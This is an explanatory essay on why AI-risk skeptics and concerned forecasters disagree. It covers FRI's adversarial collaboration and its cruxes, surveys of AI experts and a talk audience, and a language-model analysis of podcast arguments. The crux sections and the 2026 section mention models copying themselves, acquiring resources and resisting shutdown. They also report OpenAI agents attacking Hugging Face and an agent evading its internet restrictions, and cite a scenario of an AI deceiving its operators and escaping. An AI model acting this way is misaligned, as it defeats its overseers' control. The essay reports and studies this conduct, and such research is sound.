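FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but didn't ask during the project whether that group understood their arguments. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, while three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied.

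These figures are weak evidence of understanding, because people can be satisfied with a polite, hardworking opponent who never grasped their point. In further comments, some participants said the other group misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. These complaints don't prove a misunderstanding, because people often feel misunderstood when someone hears them out and still disagrees.

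In their executive summary, Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" that poor understanding, weak participants and lack of engagement don't explain the disagreement. In their conclusion, they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" is the better description. They have good evidence on engagement, since participants worked for 80 hours. But they acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarize an argument.

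### Two exchanges from the forum

The forum discussions that Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce better show how deep the understanding went. In one, Kim, a skeptic, began by describing the concerned view that AI might speed up its own development, which would make forecasting hard and could lead to "wild" rates of progress. Kim then objected, much as Grace does, that technology has long helped to improve technology without progress exploding. Kim also argued that companies could already employ a thousand times as many clever people on AI but don't because of the cost, so AI researchers that cost as much as human ones might change little.

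Xander corrected the description, replying that concerned people know other technologies improve themselves but think growth has always been limited by the number of people inventing things. Xander added that a company can build a data center full of digital minds much faster than humans can raise a generation of children. On the second objection, Xander agreed that brains aren't the only thing limiting the AI companies, but argued that AI researchers would cost a small fraction of what human ones do. Kim had already granted that cheaper researchers would be "a different story", so the two now had a factual question to argue about. Kim replied that Google has plenty of money to hire more researchers and chooses not to, which doesn't address what Google would do if researchers were nearly free.

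In the final survey, Kim summarized the argument by saying that self-improvement is possible and makes future abilities hard to predict. This is almost what Kim had written before Xander answered, and it doesn't mention inventors or costs. Survey answers have to be short, so Kim may have understood more than this one shows. But the answer would count as a match in a comparison of headings, even though it leaves out the main part of Xander's argument.

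The other exchange was between Blake and FRI's own moderators, who took the concerned side for the sake of discussion. Blake doubted that a superintelligent system would rampage around the universe collecting resources. A moderator replied with the argument from instrumental convergence. Blake answered partly by asking again why an immortal machine with no genes to pass on would want to create more AI systems. This is a good question about a drive to reproduce, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one, because extra copies would help with nearly any large project. Blake's more relevant answer was that an AI might be content with a few solar panels and a quiet place to do mathematics forever, and so have little use for the rest of the planet.

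A second moderator then tried to restate Blake's position, asking whether the main doubt was that AI could build something able to make Earth uninhabitable or that it would choose to. Blake said that both mattered about equally, and that humanity's ability and determination to control AI, which neither option included, mattered at least as much. One question and one reply were enough to find this omission, but the survey did not allow such exchanges.

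### Whether the skeptics' resistance counts against the case for worry

Some readers took the study as evidence about AI risk itself. One commenter on the institute's post argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. In the commenter's view, if such an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter said they would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%, even though these would still have been far below the concerned group's.

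The same commenter thought bias was more likely on the concerned side, because people working on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast to 2%. Another reader attributed the difference in argument style not to bias but to the fact that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Skeptics can therefore point to the historical record, whereas concerned people have to explain why the future will be different. If that is right, the concerned group had the easier job in the survey, because the skeptics' case is shorter and so easier to summarize.

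The first commenter's inference requires that the skeptics understood the argument they resisted. FRI's evidence supports this for the main claims, but less so for the reasons behind them or for the idea that survival is what needs explaining. The same inference also applies to the skeptics' case, since the concerned group heard it and it barely changed their views. The commenter gives the skeptics' resistance more weight because of their forecasting records, but several of the concerned participants had strong records too.

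Those records mostly concern political questions that resolved within two years. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views on long-term existential risks. If they are mostly skeptics, the skeptics' refusal to change their views in 2023 will look more like good judgment, though people who forecast well for 2030 may not do so for 2100.

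## What the forecasters' disagreement rested on

Misunderstanding explains at most part of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study, so FRI also looked for factual disagreements. If the two camps expected different things from AI by 2030, they could see by then which was right, and each could say in advance how much the result would change its estimate of the risk.

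### The search for cruxes

FRI's staff and the participants proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked each participant to spend around ten minutes on each. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more carefully worded questions. Three of the four concern events by 2030, and the fourth, about economic growth, runs to 2070.

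For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, since the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, must average to the participant's current forecast.

People often call an event a crux if it would change their mind dramatically, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags or green flags, and wanted instead to find cruxes that would matter on average. For example, if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate disasters by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so it was a poor crux.

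### How much one answer is worth

The study's measure for a single person is the value of information, which is how much the answer to a question would change that person's forecast on average. In one of the report's examples, a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. The forecaster would put the risk at 6.2% if the event happened and at 29.7% if it didn't. The event must be good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment. The numbers fit together, because

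0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The forecaster therefore has a 20% chance of coming down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of going up by 4.7. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't simply average these changes, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They used a logarithmic measure instead. When a forecast moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

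With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for the drop to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

That number means little without a comparison to the best possible question, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Knowing the answer for certain would be worth 0.244 to this forecaster, so the crux is about 5% as informative. For at least half of the concerned group, the best question in the study reached about 5% or more. The corresponding figure for the skeptics was between 9% and 10%.

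The skeptics' percentage is higher only because they had so little uncertainty to remove. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Even an excellent crux will therefore probably leave a skeptic's forecast about where it started.

### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. The study therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

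The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests leading AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that such systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This was the best crux for 49 of the pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The second-best crux, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, was best for seven.

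Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with the pair whose result was the median.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The measure needs one probability for the event, so the researchers converted both forecasts to odds and took the geometric mean:

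√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%.

Using this weight, they report an expected gap of 21.48 points, or 5.35% less than the original 22.7. The plain weighted average is slightly higher:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7.

The published figure seems to come from measuring the reduction on the logarithmic scale and then applying it to the gap in points. Either way, one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would narrow the 23-point gap by about one point.

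If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's worry would rise much more, widening the gap between them. The gap still narrows on average because the evaluators probably won't find the abilities, and Yael would then worry less.

Even this small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. So the crux narrows the gap only to the extent that one gives weight to Blake's belief that the dangerous abilities are less likely to appear.

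The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Xander would have given a higher estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have been a bit less worried because evaluators would have been good enough to catch it. Among the skeptics, only James thought the abilities weren't very likely to be dangerous. He pointed out that a system might barely have them, that the question didn't require it to harm anyone, and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safeguards.

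The researchers didn't ask what would happen if several cruxes came true together, so adding up the 5% reductions wouldn't show how much of the disagreement those events would remove in combination. They also acknowledge that better cruxes may exist.

### Different evidence for each camp

The table gives median answers for some of the 2030 questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's answers.

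| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Skeptics: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
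| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.00%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1.00%, 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

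For each camp, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people who reason as that camp does would change their minds. If superforecasters became worried, a skeptic could assume that something had happened to worry them, but might not assume this about alignment researchers. Gus said of the researchers that "if they don't convince me now," he or she might not update if they changed their minds. So participants probably didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers.

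Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would, on average, widen the gap between the groups. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their own estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the gap was more likely to widen than to narrow.

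Both camps were interested in their peers, but otherwise they wanted to know about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment. The skeptics' best questions were about lethal technology, AI interfering in elections by itself, and developers having to shut down a system that sought power. This matches the skeptics' reasons for their low estimates, since many thought killing everyone is hard and AI systems won't seek power by default. A concerned writer who wants to persuade skeptics would therefore do better to look for a demonstration than to improve the theory.

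These conditional forecasts were rather unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused the two escalating disasters. For the one-hour version of the question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting forecast. One participant answered 90% and another 6%. The concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, but some lowered them during the study because governments were paying attention.

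### Why economic growth mattered little

Learning whether US growth had averaged 4% by 2030 had no value for the median member of either group, although Robin Hanson expects economic data to give people warning before AI becomes dangerous. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Many also thought 4% growth was unremarkable, and one recalled that the United States had exceeded it every year from 1997 to 2000, during the internet boom.

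One of the one-hour questions asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was a 43% chance in the concerned group and a 2% chance in the skeptical group, and every concerned forecast was higher than every skeptical one. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question in the study.

But participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Ten would have raised their estimates of the risk, eight would have lowered them and four wouldn't have changed them. Stella, who was concerned about AI risk, reasoned that an economy growing so fast would mean people had found a way to control very capable AI. Others thought AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. So people may agree on whether AI will transform the economy and still disagree about the danger.

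Some other familiar topics, including whether AI would write successful apps by itself and whether the US government would require testing, were also of no use to the median member of either group. This was sometimes because of how a question was worded. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but a question about four published demonstrations of it was of little use to them, since Ume thought such demonstrations wouldn't be very difficult to produce.

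### The next thousand years

The camps agreed more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what it would do. The median probability given to AI reaching that level by then was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

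| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, led with this result: even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

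The result makes it harder to describe the skeptics as thinking AI is harmless, but the original disagreement remains. The skeptics' median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other group's was 12%, a 600-fold difference. The gap was still large when FRI asked about an outcome that could leave survivors. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

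Participants also gave the year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants said that such a change wouldn't necessarily be bad.

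To understand why the skeptics expected a gap of centuries between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, the researchers held follow-up calls with three of them and reread what the group had written. The skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks may be important and stay hard for a long time, as with self-driving cars. They also argued that machines may learn to think well long before they can handle physical objects well, and that power in the physical world may require both. Finally, people might build powerful AI but not use it widely, because it costs too much or because they decide not to. The skeptics' median probability for that outcome by 2100 was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

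The camps also differed over what AI systems would want. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that a few skeptics thought this was high. Dean argued that deception uses resources and makes a system perform worse. Ash compared violence to hunting, in which predators choose their attacks carefully to avoid injury. Others hoped that people would build only limited systems, but Stella replied that somebody would eventually give a highly intelligent one an open-ended goal. If the other systems were safe only because their abilities were strictly limited, they would be unable to stop the dangerous one. Ash's comparison is more reassuring about AI that people can still hurt than about the far stronger systems Stella had in mind.

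### Slow change, lost species and theory

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the dispute to beliefs that aren't about AI. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics thought a prediction of humanity's sudden end needed extraordinary evidence, because humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

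The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Blake noted that people often predict a new technology will kill off an old one, but they turn out to be more attached to the old one, or to find it more useful, than expected. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread across the world. One of them lowered a forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened.

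Blake answered a version of this comparison by asking who would try to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the earth. People kill the ones in their homes, but most cockroaches live nowhere near a house. This is a fair reply to the idea that a superior species sets out to exterminate inferior ones. It is less effective against Xander's argument that an AI could destroy people because it had other uses for the earth's resources. Large mammals may be the better comparison, because they need a lot of land and food, as people do.

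The camps' attitudes to theory are clearest in their answers about alignment. Both gave a 5% chance that a widely accepted theoretical solution would exist by 2030. Such a solution would have lowered the median concerned forecast to 2% and left the median skeptic's forecast unchanged. Blake explained on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Wesley, who was concerned, thought worry was justified without a long chain of theory, because people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

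Both camps knew that their preferred way of reasoning sometimes fails. The researchers couldn't say why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other. They noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, and some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These impressions are very weak evidence, because there were only 22 participants and they were selected because they disagreed.

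### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. The institute found that forecasters had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
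| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Most of the skeptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters from this tournament, so the misses are some evidence against the skeptics' expectation of slow change. But on green technology, the superforecasters' more cautious forecasts were closer than the experts'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

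Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change or that present trends would continue. FRI also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk. The check therefore doesn't show which camp to trust about 2100. The misses on AI count against the superforecasters' views on how fast AI would progress, but speed was only part of the dispute, and the skeptics had said that most advances in ability would hardly change their risk estimates.

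Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a later survey in which the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual best was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests but 20 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. These respondents were forecasting much less far ahead than those in 2022, so their success is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

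### The cruxes in 2026

The question about evaluators stays open until the end of 2030, and FRI hasn't announced an answer. A "yes" requires METR, or a project that a panel judges to have similar aims, to conclude that leading models have all three abilities:

- They can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- They can independently obtain the money, computing power or other resources that they need.
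- They can successfully resist being shut down outside a controlled environment.

The evidence has to come from the real world or from tests that closely simulate it, and each evaluator decides what counts as effective. The criteria don't specify how hard the shutdown must be to resist. Restarting from a spare copy on a rented server is much easier than hiding in a well-guarded data center, and skeptics and concerned people may have had different cases in mind when forecasting.

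The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests are most relevant to the first two abilities. But a model may pass tests of separate skills without being able to combine them, and copying itself wouldn't show that it could resist a serious attempt to shut it down.

The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 happened in the real world, so it is closer to the sort of demonstration the skeptics asked for. METR published an investigation of it in August. Reconstructing one incident does not establish that leading models have all three abilities, and the third is still the hardest to show. In September, when another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, the company stopped the training run within hours.

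That September incident may come closer to meeting one of the skeptics' own cruxes. The question was whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking or evading its developer's restrictions, and the developer would then try to disable or destroy it. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 30%. A panel could reasonably decide either way on whether stopping a training run counts as disabling the system. But even a clear "yes" would have left the median skeptic at only 0.20%.

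Another crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters by 2030. The skeptics' median probability was 19% and the concerned group's was 33%. FRI has since said that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares new models with results that people produced in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also said that the best people were still slightly ahead, and predicted that AI would catch up in about six months. If it does, the participants' answers suggest that few will change their minds about catastrophe, since the median skeptic would have raised their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

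Neither camp is known to have changed its view since the study ended. FRI's accuracy check scored forecasts from 2022 and didn't report new estimates of the risk. The study was later published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle that replaced the 2024 report's "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration with its "limits". The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and answering it requires surveying the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030.

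## Surveys and text analysis of what each side knows

The 22 people in the 2023 forecasting study had two months of paid discussion to learn their opponents' case. Most people who argue about AI risk have had no such help, so they probably understand the other side less well.

Researchers who study larger groups usually measure something easier than understanding, such as whether people know certain terms (familiarity) or change their estimates after hearing an argument (persuasion). Someone who understands an argument can explain why its supporters believe it, in words they would accept. An engineer could recognize every term in the case for worrying about AI and still misstate it, and a listener could leave a lecture alarmed without being able to say why.

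### Which safety concepts AI experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

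Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety, with answers running from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Had never or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 8% |

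According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew the concept fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Even so, if asked about it by name, most of these experts could hardly have explained this idea, which is one of the main steps in the case for worry.

Respondents who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have known the idea. Field also asked about machine-learning terms, and 43% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard the name. The term means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, which is roughly what people do whenever they train an ordinary neural network. And 51% of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently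 advanced AI, a claim closely related to instrumental convergence.

Respondents also rated nine statements that Field based on objections a language model picked out of 42 interviews with AI experts. These objections came from real people, whereas writers worried about AI risk have imagined many of theirs. One statement was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. A writer who answers this objection isn't attacking a straw man, though a skeptic might have a stronger objection.

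The answers also suggest that many respondents don't belong clearly to either camp. While 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

All four safety terms come from the literature of people who worry about AI. Field didn't test whether the safety researchers knew the skeptics' arguments, such as those about how slowly new technology spreads through an economy, so the survey can reveal ignorance on only one side.

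### Why the link with concern says little about its cause

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), though Field describes such links as strong in the conclusion. Familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. The largest difference was over whether people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought so, compared with 41% of the others.

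Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and they learn the terms as they read. A person's job can also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Suppose 20 of 100 experts know a term, and half of those 20 are concerned, as are half of the other 80. Then add eight safety researchers who all know the term and are all concerned. Now 64% of the people who know the term are concerned (18 of 28), compared with 50% of the rest. There is a 14-point gap even though knowing the term made no difference among the original 100.

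The survey included a small experiment that tested the causal claim more directly. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

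This result is weak evidence too. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have shown up. However, some of the written comments came from people who had followed an argument and rejected it. One objected that the reading extended a trend without allowing for a plateau in progress, an objection that teaching the person more vocabulary probably wouldn't resolve.

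### Extracting arguments from a podcast

Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak, who study organizations, used recorded conversations instead of a questionnaire. For *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which usually last two or three hours. Their procedure relies on language models at nearly every step:

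1. Software transcribes any episode that has no official transcript. Models divide the conversation by topic and summarize what the guest said.
2. From the summaries, models extract each conclusion about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises that support it. They add unstated premises that the argument needs, on the assumption that the guest is trying to be coherent.
3. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation, and each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
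4. They compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and check whether one person could hold both.
5. If not, they look for the premises that conflict. A conflict that doesn't depend on any other is a "root".

At most stages two models work separately, and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision. Pairing each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones gives 9,222 pairs. Forty were excluded because both conclusions came from the same guest. The models found a disagreement in 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs, and could trace all but 49 of those disagreements to particular premises.

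The next table gives the average makeup of the root disagreements. The last column shows the makeup expected if each type of premise were as common among the root disagreements as among all premises.

| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 17% |
| Definitional | 4% | 5% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots. The guests disagreed mainly about how AI would behave and what would happen, and much less about whether the outcome would be bad. The share of moral disagreements may be smaller than 11%, because the "evaluative" label also covers rules about evidence. For example, the models gave this label to the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

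The finding about values is less secure than it looks, though. In the December 2025 version, guests had left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, so the models supplied them. For example, they added the premise that humanity's destruction would be bad to the argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. He would surely agree, but if the models supply such common values for everyone, the analysis may miss a guest who doesn't share them, such as someone who would accept AI systems as humanity's successors.

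### Whether the guests would recognize their arguments

Truong and her colleagues claim that their method recovers much of what adversarial collaboration found. A rough comparison with the forecasting study supports this for the lists of arguments. Their catalog of the guests' arguments has counterparts to at least five of the six arguments the skeptics gave for themselves. These include the two that the concerned group left out: that AI has no evolved drive to dominate, and that nobody can see a path to superintelligence soon. The catalog also contains, from only one guest, a version of the argument the skeptics missed, that many things must go right for a complex system to work while one failure can break it.

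The catalog also shows that some people hold crude versions of the case for worry. Four guests described hostile machines rising against their creators, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. Safety researchers often complain when skeptics respond to this story, but the skeptics did not make it up.

However, the researchers don't report checking the extracted arguments with the guests. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the arguments, found no invented content and had no reservations about 196. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries. Agreement between the models doesn't rule out errors either, since they can share a misreading. The models also agreed less on finer judgments. Both working models found the same conflict, in the same premises, for only 60% of the existential-risk disagreements.

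The results can change a lot between versions, as they did for Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy. In the December 2025 version, their disagreement had one root, whether people can control advanced AI at all, which the models classed as factual. The revised version has three: whether progress will be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant when a first failure could be the last. The revised account is more informative, but neither man has said which account is right.

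LeCun's extracted conclusion is that the risks are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development. Yampolskiy's is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These conclusions may not conflict, since an aviation engineer could say both things about aircraft.

The models sometimes also strengthened a guest's argument. Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses. The models contrasted this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of an AI that deceives its operators and escapes, which they described as "testable", though that claim appears in none of the premises they extracted from Yudkowsky. Andreessen would probably dispute the description, and Yudkowsky might not have chosen to answer him that way.

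In a real adversarial collaboration, either man could have objected, as Xander did when Kim misdescribed the concerned view in the forecasting study. Podcast guests interviewed years apart can't object. Some of their apparent disagreements may also be due to timing, since a guest who made a forecast in 2018, before ChatGPT, may have since abandoned it.

The method also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The forecasting study traced much of the forecasters' disagreement to such a dispute. Truong and her colleagues call the three roots of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement "researchable questions". They may be right, but resolving even the forecasters' best shared crux was expected to narrow the gap between them only slightly.

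### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

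In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked respondents to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. After the event, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the abstract reports as a rise to 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

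| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, people who had heard more about the arguments gave estimates similar to everyone else's. This differs from Field's result, although people who choose to attend a talk with this title are hardly typical. Afterward, those who had known least gave higher estimates than the rest. Someone who surveyed the audience only then might have concluded that learning about AI risk makes people less worried.

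The pattern could mean that newcomers learned arguments the others already knew, or that they were readier to trust a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of greater clarity. But confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little before, and an hour spent mostly on one side of a dispute can make people feel surer.

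The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to see whether the changes lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the event. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, though the answers were anonymous.

None of the questions required people to explain an argument. Someone whose estimate rose from 30% to 70% may have understood why Soares expects superintelligent AI to have the wrong goals, or may only have remembered that he was well informed and frightened. Two self-described experts lowered their estimates, perhaps because they understood Soares but found Kestin's counterarguments better. To measure understanding, the organizers could have asked people to write down the best case for each side before and after the event. Soares could then have marked the summaries of his view,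 and a skeptic could have marked the others, without either knowing which were written before the talk.
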